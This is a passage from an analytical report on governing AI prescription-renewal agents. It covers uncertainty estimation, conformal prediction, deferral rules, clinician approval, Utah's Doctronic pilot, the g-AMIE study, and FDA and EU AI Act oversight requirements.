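This threshold is easy to confuse with the treatment threshold, which doctors already know. Pauker and Kassirer introduced the treatment threshold in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*. It is the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat when no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) restate the derivation in *The threshold model revisited*. Treating and not treating are equally good when the probability of disease equals harm/(harm + benefit), where benefit is how much better off a patient with the disease is if treated, and harm is how much worse off a patient without the disease is if treated.

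Suppose a doctor thinks there is a 60% chance that a man has lasting high blood pressure, and she cannot get more readings. If the benefit of treating him if he has the condition is four times the harm of treating him if he doesn't, she should treat him when the probability is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Her estimate is above that threshold, so she should treat him.

There is still a 40% chance that the patient does not have the disease, but that is not the probability that the doctor's decision is wrong, because any competent doctor with the same facts would make the same choice. If an agent used that 40% in the reject rule, it would defer the case to a clinician who knew no more than it did. The reject rule must therefore count an action as wrong only if a panel of doctors would reject it on the facts available at the time. By that definition, the risk in this case could be 1%.

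The two thresholds can also disagree in the other direction. If the agent has misread the record and the true probability of disease is 10%, its reasoning about benefit and harm may be correct and still lead to the wrong treatment. The treatment threshold assumes the agent's probability estimate is right, whereas the reject rule has to account for the chance that it is wrong.

Some medical researchers have applied the treatment threshold to referral, which bears on the question of who decides. The malaria paper extends the threshold to include referral to a higher level of care, and *Determinants of referral for suspected coronary artery disease* uses it to explain when doctors refer patients. But both models compare the threshold with the patient's probability of disease, and neither includes the referring doctor's own chance of error.

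### Getting a confidence figure from a language model

A language model produces text, so a clinic needs a way to estimate p from the model's behaviour. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) compares three families of methods and relates them to a fourth, in which a separate model does the scoring.

**Token probabilities.** A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. If the clinic makes the model answer with a single word, a probability of 0.97 on "renew" can serve as its confidence. This measure requires no extra computation and has a basis in information theory. In free text, however, it partly reflects the choice of words, because "renew at 10 mg" and "continue the current dose" can mean the same thing but split the probability between them. Oh and colleagues add that most leading models don't consistently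 provide these probabilities to users.

The clinic can ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works with any model and adds almost no cost, but there is no theoretical guarantee that the percentage reflects how often the model is wrong. Oh and colleagues warn that stated confidence becomes inflated and less reliable as an agent's working memory fills with long, noisy material, and patient records are often long and noisy.

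The clinic can run the same request several times, with some randomness in the model's choices, and count the answers. If nine runs out of ten produce "renew", the agreement is 90%. Ten runs are too few to measure a 2% disagreement, which would take at least fifty runs for every request. High agreement can also be misleading when all the runs share a mistake. If the pharmacy search misses the potassium supplement, all fifty runs can use the same incomplete list and recommend renewal.

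A second model can act as a verifier, reading the case and the proposed action and estimating the chance that the action is wrong. The closest method Oh and colleagues describe is the process reward model, which scores each step of a piece of reasoning. Developers then combine the scores by multiplying them or taking the lowest. A verifier could catch the supplement if it queried the pharmacy record itself, but if it read only the agent's summary, it would miss anything the summary left out.

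Oh and colleagues tested two scores based on token probabilities, along with stated confidence, on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes records in a database. They ran GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on retail and telecom tasks and measured how often each score ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 50%, and the twelve results ranged from 47% to 69%. None of the tasks was medical, so the results don't show how well the scores would work for medical models. They do suggest that a clinic should not assume that a score developed for single questions will work for an agent completing a whole task.

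None of these scores starts out as an error probability, so before using one, a clinic would have to collect past cases with known answers and measure how often the agent was wrong at each level of the score. If proposals with 98% stated confidence were wrong 10% of the time, the clinic can treat "98%" as 90%.

### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction converts any such score into a set of plausible answers with a statistical guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the version statisticians use most. The lisinopril agent could use it as follows.

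1. The clinic takes 99 past requests that played no part in building the agent. For each, a panel of doctors chooses the correct answer from "renew", "test first" and "change treatment".
2. The clinic looks up the probability the model gave to the panel's answer and subtracts it from one. A model that gave the correct answer 0.95 gets a score of 0.05, and one that gave it 0.2 gets 0.8. High scores mean bad misses.
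3. The clinic sorts the scores from smallest to largest and chooses an error level, here 10%. The formula multiplies the number of cases plus one by 90% and rounds up if necessary. Since 100 × 0.9 = 90, the 90th smallest score becomes the cut-off. Say it is 0.7.
4. For a new patient, the system keeps every answer whose score would be 0.7 or less, which means every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3.

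If the model gives "renew" 0.9 for the next patient, the set contains only that answer, and the clinic could let the agent proceed. If the model gives "renew" 0.5 and "test first" 0.4, both stay in the set and the agent should defer.

The guarantee is that at least 90% of such sets will contain the correct answer. This is because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and in 90 of those places it is no higher than the cut-off. The guarantee does not depend on a good model. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that even random scores would yield valid sets, but the sets would be large and useless. An agent with a poor score would therefore defer nearly every patient.

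One condition of the guarantee is that the clinic must choose its scoring method without using the calibration cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines split conformal prediction this way. A clinic that tried several scores on the 99 cases and kept the one that gave the best results would weaken the guarantee.

The 90% is an average over all patients and over possible draws of the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates note that this simple version tends to cover hard subgroups too rarely and easy ones too often. If 90 patients in 100 are easy and their sets contain the right answer 97% of the time, the method can meet its target while covering the ten hard patients only 27% of the time. Some extensions calibrate each group separately, but they need enough cases in each group, and someone has to identify the groups beforehand.

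The guarantee applies to all sets together, including those with two or three answers, on which the agent defers. Sets with only one answer are more likely to miss the correct answer. If 10 of 100 patients' sets miss it, and all 10 are among the 50 sets with a single answer, the agent's selective risk (its error rate when it acts) is 20%. A clinic that wants a selective risk of 2% must measure or control it directly.

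The 90% guarantee applies to patients overall, so we cannot use it to determine whether the set for the woman with the supplement contains the correct answer. She may belong to a group in which the method nearly always fails, even if it succeeds for 90% of all patients.

The guarantee also depends on the population staying the same. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) stresses that the calibration scores must be representative of the scores that occur in use. If the clinic takes over the patients of a nearby kidney unit, its 99 old cases no longer represent the people who request renewals. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) derives a weaker bound, 90% minus three error terms, for data whose order matters, such as readings that depend on earlier ones. The clinic would need to estimate those terms to know how much of its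 guarantee remains.

### Learning to defer

The reject rule assigns the same loss to every deferral, as if the clinician who receives the case were always right. Learning to defer drops this assumption. For each patient, the system estimates the probability p that the agent is wrong and the probability q that the clinician would be. The expected loss is p × L if the agent acts and d + q × L if it defers, so the agent should act when p × L is smaller. With the lisinopril clinic's figures, the agent acts if its risk of error exceeds the clinician's by less than two percentage points.

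| Invented case | Agent's risk | Clinician's risk | Average loss if the agent acts | Average loss if it defers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine renewal | 1% | 1% | 0.5 | 1.5 | Agent |
| Interaction that people often overlook | 5% | 4% | 2.5 | 3 | Agent |
| Unusual history that the clinician knows well | 5% | 1% | 2.5 | 1.5 | Clinician |
| Contradictory test results | 20% | 20% | 10 | 11 | Agent |

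A plain 2% threshold would have deferred the second case, with a slightly worse expected result. The method is attractive because it sends clinicians the cases where they help most, which are not always the ones where the agent is least sure.

In the last row, the agent acts despite a one-in-five chance of error because a clinician would do no better and would cost more. Most doctors would find that alarming. A sensible clinic would cap p, forbidding the agent to act above the cap whatever the value of q, or would first look for a way to reduce the uncertainty.

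Developers can train the part of a model that answers and the part that decides whether to abstain either separately, one after the other, or together. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* describes both approaches for reject options in general. In learning to defer, joint training lets the model focus on patients whom clinicians handle badly.

The difficulty is estimating q. The clinic needs cases in which a clinician made a decision and someone else established the right answer. If it treats the clinician's decision as correct, q is zero by definition and the method reduces to Chow's rule. Clinicians also differ in accuracy, and the same doctor may be less accurate at the end of a long queue of deferrals than when the clinic collected its data.

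### How uncertainty builds up over several steps

The rules so far treat a renewal as one decision, but an agent reaches it through a chain of searches, questions and checks. If there are ten steps and each is independently right 99% of the time, all ten will be right about 90% of the time (0.99^10). Each step would pass a 2% threshold, but the renewal as a whole would have a nearly 10% risk of error. To keep the total risk at 2%, each step would have to be right about 99.8% of the time.

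The result therefore depends on how the steps are combined. Oh and colleagues add up the uncertainty of each action and each reply from a user or tool to get the total for an agent's run. On their logarithmic scale, adding uncertainties is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Many existing methods instead average the steps or take the worst one. For the ten lisinopril steps, both of these methods would give 99%, and the agent would renew the prescription.

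The steps in a real task are rarely independent. Ten steps that are each right 99% of the time could all succeed in anywhere from 90% to 99% of cases, depending on how much their errors overlap. The rate is higher if the same few difficult patients cause most of the errors, because fewer runs then contain an error. Mistakes also spread from one step to the next. If the agent opens the wrong patient's record at the first step, every later step may run perfectly on the wrong data. Accuracy figures for each step, measured on clean inputs, would then make the chain look safer than it is.

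Uncertainty can also fall during a run, because the agent can check a database or ask the patient a question. Oh and colleagues criticise existing methods for ignoring this. When they averaged the agents' uncertainty at each turn on τ²-bench, the curves for failed and successful runs were hard to distinguish. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. A clinic that relied on rising uncertainty as a warning would miss failures like these.

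Replies from users and tools are also uncertain. A patient may misremember a dose, and a pharmacy feed may be a week late. Oh and colleagues tested whether the agent's model could estimate how predictable a simulated customer's messages were, and its estimates differed markedly from those of the model that wrote the messages. An agent can therefore be confident in its reasoning and still misjudge how far to trust the replies it receives.

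### Asking before deferring

A threshold lets the agent choose only between acting and deferring, but a third option is often better. Suppose the agent estimates a 6% risk that renewal would be wrong, mainly because the record does not show whether the patient uses a salt substitute containing potassium. The expected loss is 6% × 50 = 3 from acting and 1 from deferring. The agent could also ask the patient, which would add a loss of perhaps 0.1 for her time.

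Say there is a 90% chance that she answers no, which lowers the risk to 1%, and a 10% chance that she answers yes, which raises it to 51%. After a no, the agent renews, with an average loss of 0.5. After a yes, it defers, with a loss of 1. Asking adds a loss of 0.1, so the average loss from asking first is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.65, which is lower than the average loss from either acting or deferring at once. If the agent had deferred without asking, the clinician would probably have started with the same question.

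*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) applies a similar structure to diagnostic tests, replacing the single treatment threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and orders the test only between them, where its result could change what she does. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risks as well as on the treatment.

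An agent can use the same logic to decide when not to ask. A question is useless if every possible answer would lead to the same action, or if the patient can't know the answer. Asking her how well her kidneys are working, for example, would not replace a blood test. If the agent is uncertain because it has seen few patients like her, it should defer, because her answers can't make up for that lack of experience.

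To choose correctly, the agent needs to know the source of its uncertainty as well as the amount. Aleatoric uncertainty remains because the clinical question is open, for example when two drugs suit a patient equally well. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's knowledge. Oh and colleagues list telling the two apart as an unsolved problem for agents, since high uncertainty at a step may mean that the agent lacks knowledge or that several next steps are equally valid.

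### A survey of 136 prescribing clinicians

LaRocco and colleagues build this distinction into their proposal for regulating autonomous prescribing. They have in mind Utah's renewal pilot, which covers 192 drugs, and H.R. 238, a bill in the US Congress that would allow an AI system to qualify as a prescriber. They set three minimum conditions. The agent must have calibrated confidence and stop when that confidence falls below a threshold. When it hands over a case, it must show whether the uncertainty is epistemic or aleatoric. It must also record its reasoning for each decision so that others can audit it and assign liability. They argue that regulatory guidelines tend to focus on average performance at the time of clearance, which is little help in judging whether the agent should have acted in a particular patient's case.

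Proponents would have the agent present the competing options when uncertainty is aleatoric, but show only the patient's data when it is epistemic. A recommendation made under epistemic uncertainty has no validated basis, and automation bias could lead the clinician to accept it anyway.

An online survey, sent to email lists at several institutions, tested support for these conditions. The analysis covered answers from 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority. Three-quarters were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. About 86% already used AI in their work. The survey defined a calibrated escalation mechanism as one that halts the agent and routes the case to a clinician when confidence falls below a set level.

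| Question | Main answers |
|---|---|
| Do you support AI prescribing without a clinician's sign-off? | For refills of low-risk drugs, 23.5% for patients without complex conditions and 14% for complex patients; 5% or less for every other category |
| Does calibrated escalation affect your willingness to permit AI prescribing? | 67.4% chose the strongest option, that they would not permit it without the mechanism |
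| How safe is each agent compared with one that never escalates? (1 = much worse, 5 = much better) | 3.71 with calibrated escalation, 2.06 with uncalibrated escalation |
| Who should set the threshold? | 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent board or another oversight body; 5.3% chose the AI company |
| What should the agent show when several drugs are defensible? | 71.0% competing options, 15.3% clinical data only |
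| What should it show when it has rarely seen such patients? | 36.9% competing options, 46.9% clinical data only |

In the third answer, clinicians rated an agent with uncalibrated escalation as less safe than one with no escalation. One possible explanation is that people relax when an alarm is silent, even if the alarm is faulty. But the survey had no question about the clinicians' reasons, and the labels "calibrated" and "uncalibrated" may have influenced the ranking.

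The last two answers support varying the display, but less strongly than the proposal needs. Preferences shifted towards withholding the recommendation, but even when the agent had little relevant experience, only a minority wanted it withheld. A rule that always hid it would go against what more than a third of these clinicians wanted.

In another set of questions, respondents rated each party's responsibility for a patient's serious drug reaction from 0 to 5. On average, they assigned more responsibility to organisations than to individuals in all four scenarios. When the agent had escalated and the clinician had agreed with it, respondents held the clinician slightly more responsible (by 0.16 points) if the agent had reported low confidence. LaRocco and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians accept more liability when they can see the uncertainty, but concede that they tested this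 only indirectly.

The 67.4% chose an answer about what they would refuse without the mechanism, which does not show that they support autonomous prescribing with a threshold. Someone who opposes AI prescribing altogether could honestly choose that answer, and no option let respondents say that they would refuse even with the mechanism. The first row of the table suggests that many would have said so, and LaRocco and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians did not broadly endorse autonomous prescribing even with calibration.

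The sample also limits what the survey can show. Most respondents worked in a single university-associated hospital system, the paper does not report a response rate, and LaRocco and colleagues expect some bias towards negative answers because the topic is polarising. More fundamentally, respondents were stating preferences about an imagined product. Nobody in the survey used an agent, received its deferrals during a busy clinic or saw how often its confidence was wrong. Respondents chose who should set the threshold but were not asked whether it should be 2% or 10%, or how many extra cases they would review to have the lower figure. LaRocco and colleagues know of only one published prospective trial of autonomous prescribing, in which an algorithm chose a preventive drug for transplant patients and physicians could veto it.

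They also consider the objection that narrow scope and conservative design could provide safety without fragile uncertainty estimates. They reply that once a system has authority to prescribe, clinicians and auditors need some signal for each decision, even an imperfect one. They accept that the result would look more like closely supervised decision support than an autonomous agent.

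## The case for a clinician's approval of every consequential decision

An uncertainty threshold can miss cases where the agent is confidently wrong, and a fixed scope can miss dangers that nobody wrote down. A third camp would address both problems by having a clinician approve every consequential decision before it takes effect. The lisinopril agent would then stay at level A2, where a clinician authorises each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy.

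### The licensing board's letter

In January 2026, Utah agreed to let the startup Doctronic renew prescriptions with AI in a staged pilot. The state's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the system had gone live. On 20 April, eleven of the board's fourteen members (eight physicians and three physician assistants) asked for the pilot to be suspended immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that "each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making", because someone has to adjust doses, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the medicine still works. Without this reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

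The board's chair, Alan Smith, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed. The pilot's drug list includes blood thinners, which can become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer.

The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it went to the pharmacy. But the pilot's later phases would relax that safeguard, first to a review soon after the AI issues the prescription and then to random sampling.

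### What a clinician adds

Suppose a man of 71 asks to refill his lisinopril. His blood pressure and test results are normal, and he reports no side effects. But his doctor remembers that he has barely been eating or drinking since his wife died, which nobody entered in the record. If he is dehydrated, lisinopril could lower his blood pressure too far and strain his kidneys, so she phones him before renewing it. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, likewise told the Utah board that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse.

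This argument is weaker when the approving doctor has never met the patient and reads the same record as the agent. She can still recognise a danger that no rule mentions, such as the potassium supplement in the earlier example, but she knows nothing about the widower's meals.

The second argument is that a clinician's approval gives the patient someone who must answer for the decision. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), told Fortune (2026) that medicine is about "judgment, context, and accountability". A doctor who approves a harmful prescription renewal can face a lawsuit or lose her licence, so she has a reason to look carefully. The College considers it unresolved who would be liable if an AI system authorised the renewal. According to the AMA's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, the policies its delegates adopted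 in June 2026 treat AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. A resolution submitted to the AMA (2026) in March went further and sought model legislation against using AI as a substitute for a physician in prescribing.

Liability protects patients only if the doctor can catch errors. Say the agent proposes 1,000 prescription renewals and 50 are wrong. If she catches 40, only ten reach patients, and neither she nor the agent had to know in advance which cases were risky. If automation bias leads her to catch only ten, 40 wrong renewals go out with her signature, and everyone who handles them later will assume she checked them.

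### When approval counts as a control

The clinic's doctor might open a list of forty proposed renewals, each reading "lisinopril 10 mg, 90 days, all checks passed", with one button to approve them all. If she presses it, she authorises forty prescriptions without learning anything about the patients.

To catch the potassium supplement, the clinician would need to see the date of the last potassium test beside the date of the supplement. She must also be able to open the record, because the agent's summary would leave out whatever the agent overlooked. She needs more than fifteen seconds per case to do this, which is all that forty cases in ten minutes allow.

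The clinician must also be free to refuse. If approving takes one click but refusing requires a written justification, a busy clinician will tend to approve. A refusal must lead to a next step, such as a blood test, a short supply of tablets or a call to the patient.

Finally, the clinician has to authorise the particular case before the prescription leaves the clinic, as Liu and Liu require at A2. Signing an order that covers "all stable patients" sets a scope-of-use limit but doesn't authorise any particular case. If she reviews renewals a day later, she may find a mistake after the patient has started taking the tablets.

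### Guardrailed AMIE

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a system along these lines that Google researchers built and tested. Guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, is a version of Google's diagnostic conversation system that interviews patients but must not give them individual medical advice, including any diagnosis or any tailored recommendation about treatment, tests or lifestyle.

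One agent interviews the patient. It takes the history, lists possible diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them, then has the patient confirm a summary. A second agent screens every reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains advice. The researchers did not think a prompt alone would keep advice out, since a worried patient may press for a diagnosis and a model tuned to be helpful may give one. A third agent writes up the case in the standard format for clinical notes and drafts a message to the patient.

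A physician later reviews the case in a "clinician cockpit", which shows the note beside the full transcript so that she can check the agent's account. In one case, g-AMIE missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder less likely. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The researchers tested the system with actors playing patients in 60 scripted scenarios. It ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has since been superseded. Each actor went through the same scenario by text with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care physician, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three were barred from giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the notes without knowing their source, and nineteen others then judged the results.

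| Share of scenarios | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individual advice during the interview | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct condition ranked first (automated rating) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |
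| Reviewer's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |

Reviewers accepted g-AMIE's messages at the same rate as those from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants, although g-AMIE ranked the correct condition first much more often. A message can recommend sensible next steps even if the top-ranked diagnosis is wrong, but the equal acceptance rates suggest that a high rate is weak evidence of accuracy.

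The results for edits are less favorable to the case for approval. Reviewers thought that about 40% of sections needed clinically significant changes, but the independent judges found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after editing. In 21.7% of g-AMIE's scenarios, the edits made the diagnosis worse. The judges approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half of g-AMIE's cases. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that reviewers and judges had different ideas of what a note is for. They also report that reviewers did consistently correct invented details.

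Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. In interviews, reviewers called the work demanding and said they wanted more ways to contact the patient or escalate care.

The study involved no real patients, and the human interviewers had no training in withholding advice, which is an unusual task for a physician. The ban on advice is also hard to define. When three raters labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AI consultations, they agreed on 80% of them. In one of the new scenarios, g-AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed blood pressure log, which the evaluator did not count as definite medical advice.

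### The four criteria in American law

American law rewards this arrangement without requiring it. Software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets all four criteria in the Cures Act, which Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the agency's guidance, sets out:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
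3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion comes closest to a legal definition of meaningful approval. The FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and what data it needs, and explain in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm. The output should also show the clinician what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. In the lisinopril example, the two-year gap in the pregnancy record would appear beside the recommendation.

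The lisinopril agent might qualify for the exemption if it only advised doctors, since the FDA counts a potassium result in the patient's record as medical information, but it would be a device if it gave recommendations to patients. The FDA can still authorise devices that act with less supervision, as it did with IDx-DR and UpDoc, so the four criteria do not ban autonomy.

The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a replacement on 29 January. According to Covington (2026), a law firm, critics of the 2022 version had argued that it imposed conditions with no basis in the statute. Cooley notes that the 2022 version expected software to offer more than one recommendation. The FDA now does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software can, for example, recommend one specific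 antibiotic for a doctor to consider. The law firm Greenberg Traurig cautions that the FDA has not declared that such software satisfies the third criterion, and could change its enforcement policy.

The FDA kept the guidance's passages on automation bias and time-critical decisions but moved them from the third criterion to the fourth. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions still fails the criteria, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis for the recommendation. The new leniency therefore covers a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of a heart attack, but not one that predicts an attack in the next 24 hours. Cooley notes that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only one aeronautics article, from 2004.

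The change on single recommendations makes the doctor's review more important, because she can agree to a single option without comparing it with anything, whereas a list at least requires her to choose.

### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act directly requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not require approval of each medical decision. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. For some biometric identification systems, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article has no such rule for medicine and ties oversight to the system's risk and autonomy, so a clinic could perhaps run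 the lisinopril agent at A3 with close monitoring and a stop button.

According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most decision-support software that counts as a medical device is high-risk under the Act because device law requires an outside body to assess it. The duty will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. That is a year later than planned, under an amendment that Cooley reports took effect on 27 July 2026. The duty could still be narrowed before August 2028, since the Commission has proposed making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

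*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A hospital that gives a doctor ten minutes to review forty renewals will encourage hasty approval, however well the provider has explained the risk.

### Whether approval can scale

Opponents argue that approval will either consume the time the agent was supposed to save or become a formality. If a clinic receives 200 renewal requests a day and a careful review takes two minutes, the reviews take six hours and forty minutes. At fifteen seconds each, they take fifty minutes, but the doctor can't check much. Delay can also harm patients who run out of tablets while waiting for a signature. Fortune reports that Utah officials want to prevent lapses in medication and relieve doctors in rural areas.

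The American College of Physicians itself warns of automation bias. A doctor who approves an agent's drafts all day is at risk of it, yet under this view her judgement is the main safeguard.

One reply is that the doctor need not be present during the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues contrast g-AMIE with Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within fifteen minutes, so the number of doctors on duty limits the number of conversations. A g-AMIE reviewer can read each finished case later, as a whole. This makes scheduling easier, but the doctor must still spend time on every case.

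Supporters can also require approval only for consequential steps. The lisinopril agent could fetch results and question the patient unsupervised, so the doctor could spend her two minutes on the decision. If she still has to rush, they would give her fewer cases. This reduces the savings, but they can accept that because they regard a renewal as part of medical care. The Philadelphia Inquirer quoted the AMA as saying that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes".

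The College opposes autonomous renewals "unless and until" independent evidence shows they are safe, effective and equitable, and it would want appropriate physician oversight even then. It would not accept agreement with doctors as sufficient evidence. If 990 of 1,000 requests deserve renewal, software that approves everything will agree with competent doctors 99% of the time and miss all ten patients who needed a different decision. The College therefore wants evaluations to check whether a system misses clinically significant problems and whether it wrongly approves or denies refills.

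## The case for testing competence and widening authority in stages

The American College of Physicians wants independent evidence to settle when an agent may renew prescriptions alone. Gathering that evidence requires letting the agent build up a record. Supporters of tested competence would do this roughly as medicine does with new doctors, who pass examinations, treat patients under supervision, and take on more alone as senior colleagues see that their decisions are sound. If a doctor later proves unsafe, a board can restrict or withdraw her licence.

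The argument is strongest for general-purpose systems. The lisinopril clinic could fit its agent's scope on one page because it wanted help with one task. But a general language model can also discuss a rash, explain an insulin dose or suggest an antibiotic. To use it for all of primary care, the clinic might need a list covering 100 conditions, ten medicines for each, and four actions (start, renew, change the dose, stop). That makes 4,000 entries, not counting any for patients with two conditions. Medical boards avoid writing such lists for doctors by trying to establish that a doctor can cope with cases nobody listed.

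Supporters also object to having a clinician approve everything, because approval takes as much time in the third year as in the first week, whatever the agent's record. If a doctor has checked 2,000 lisinopril renewals in a row and changed none of them, her time might do more good elsewhere.

For the lisinopril agent, the stages could look like this (all the figures are invented).

| Stage | What the agent may do | What it must show before moving on |
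|---|---|---|
| Examination | Decide past cases, with no contact with patients | It catches every danger sign in the test, and a panel of doctors rejects at most 2% of its renewals |
| Supervision | Prepare renewals for a doctor to approve (level A2) | The doctor rejects at most 2% over six months |
| Later review | Send renewals, which a doctor checks the next day (level A3) | She finds no serious error in another six months |
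| Sampling | Send renewals, of which a doctor checks one in ten | It passes the examination again every year and after any change of model |

An agent that fell short would go back a stage. If the clinic later wanted it to change doses as well, the agent would start again at the top of the table for that task.

### A medical licence for software

Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, has argued in the journal *Health Affairs* for a framework for licensing AI. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, he wants common standards to define when a tool that works like a clinician is ready for practice. He points out that medicine adopted such standards to protect patients from unevenly trained and unproven practitioners. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that Bressman does not oppose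 AI prescribing. He objects that Utah has in effect given software a medical licence without the years of testing that a doctor goes through.

John Whyte of the American Medical Association accepts the same standard but doubts that AI tools can meet it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that he told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising medicine on their own should be held to very high standards, "just as humans are". The competency-based evaluation that the FDA has put up for discussion differs from both positions because it would judge a product that a company wants to sell, whereas a licence would treat the agent as a practitioner, with a board overseeing it.

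H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would create something like a federal licence for AI prescribers without requiring an examination. US law lets only licensed practitioners prescribe. The bill would count an AI system as one if the state has authorised it to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised the system. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It had not become law when LaRocco and colleagues discussed it in 2026. The bill sets out no stages of supervision, so the states or the FDA would have to add them. Doctronic, the company in Utah's pilot, would not tell The Philadelphia Inquirer whether it had sought the FDA's permission.

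The comparison with doctors is imperfect. An examination can sample only a small part of medicine, and it works for people because their abilities tend to go together. A doctor who can explain why lisinopril is dangerous in pregnancy can almost certainly read the date on a blood test. A language model might do the first and fail at the second, so its high score is a less reliable guide to how it will handle questions that were not on the examination. Goodman and Morgan observe, for example, that AI is much worse at signalling uncertainty than at passing medical exams.

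Doctors also change slowly, while a supplier can replace a model overnight. A doctor with a bad habit harms only her own patients, but an agent would repeat the same mistake in every clinic that used it. This uniformity also helps supervisors, because a fault that one clinic finds is probably present in the others, and the supplier can correct it everywhere at once.

### Competent at what?

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), whose members include device makers and AI developers, objected to the idea of general competence in its October comments to the FDA, arguing that the word "competency" risks implying that the software has a general, human-like ability. It wants evaluations to measure performance, reliability, limitations and safety under defined conditions of use. They should identify where a system performs reliably and where it doesn't, what remains uncertain, and which precautions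 are necessary.

This worry is reasonable for the lisinopril clinic, because an agent could answer 95% of primary care exam questions correctly and still renew prescriptions for patients with high potassium. The clinic would learn more by testing the agent on 300 renewal requests than on 3,000 questions about the rest of medicine.

Supporters of competence testing can reply that tests limited to the declared uses have the same gap as a fixed list. Patients will ask a conversational system about things its maker did not plan for, and someone should find out how it responds. The Chamber's own examples of tasks are also quite general, and much the same as what a senior doctor would look for when assessing a trainee: gathering relevant information, developing an assessment, identifying treatment options, recognising when to escalate, and responding to new information.

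So the two sides may be closer on what to test than on what a pass should allow. One way to combine their positions is to require a general examination before the agent works with any patient, then grant permission for each task based on the agent's record on that task. Five thousand good lisinopril renewals would justify less supervision of those renewals, but they would not show that the agent can choose a new dose.

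### What Utah agreed with Doctronic

Utah's pilot is the closest thing to a real trial of staged authority. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025, and it took practical effect when the service opened the following January. It runs for 12 months from signature and can be extended once by up to 12 more. As long as Doctronic keeps to the terms, the state's licensing division will not act against it for letting software authorise renewals.

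A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photograph with Surescripts, a national database of prescription records, and passes the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule. It then asks why she takes the medicine, whether it is working, and whether she has side effects, allergies or new symptoms. It also asks what other medicines and supplements she takes, whether she has been ill recently, and whether she has had the appropriate blood tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the system approves the renewal.

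The agreement combines a fixed scope with rules for deferral:

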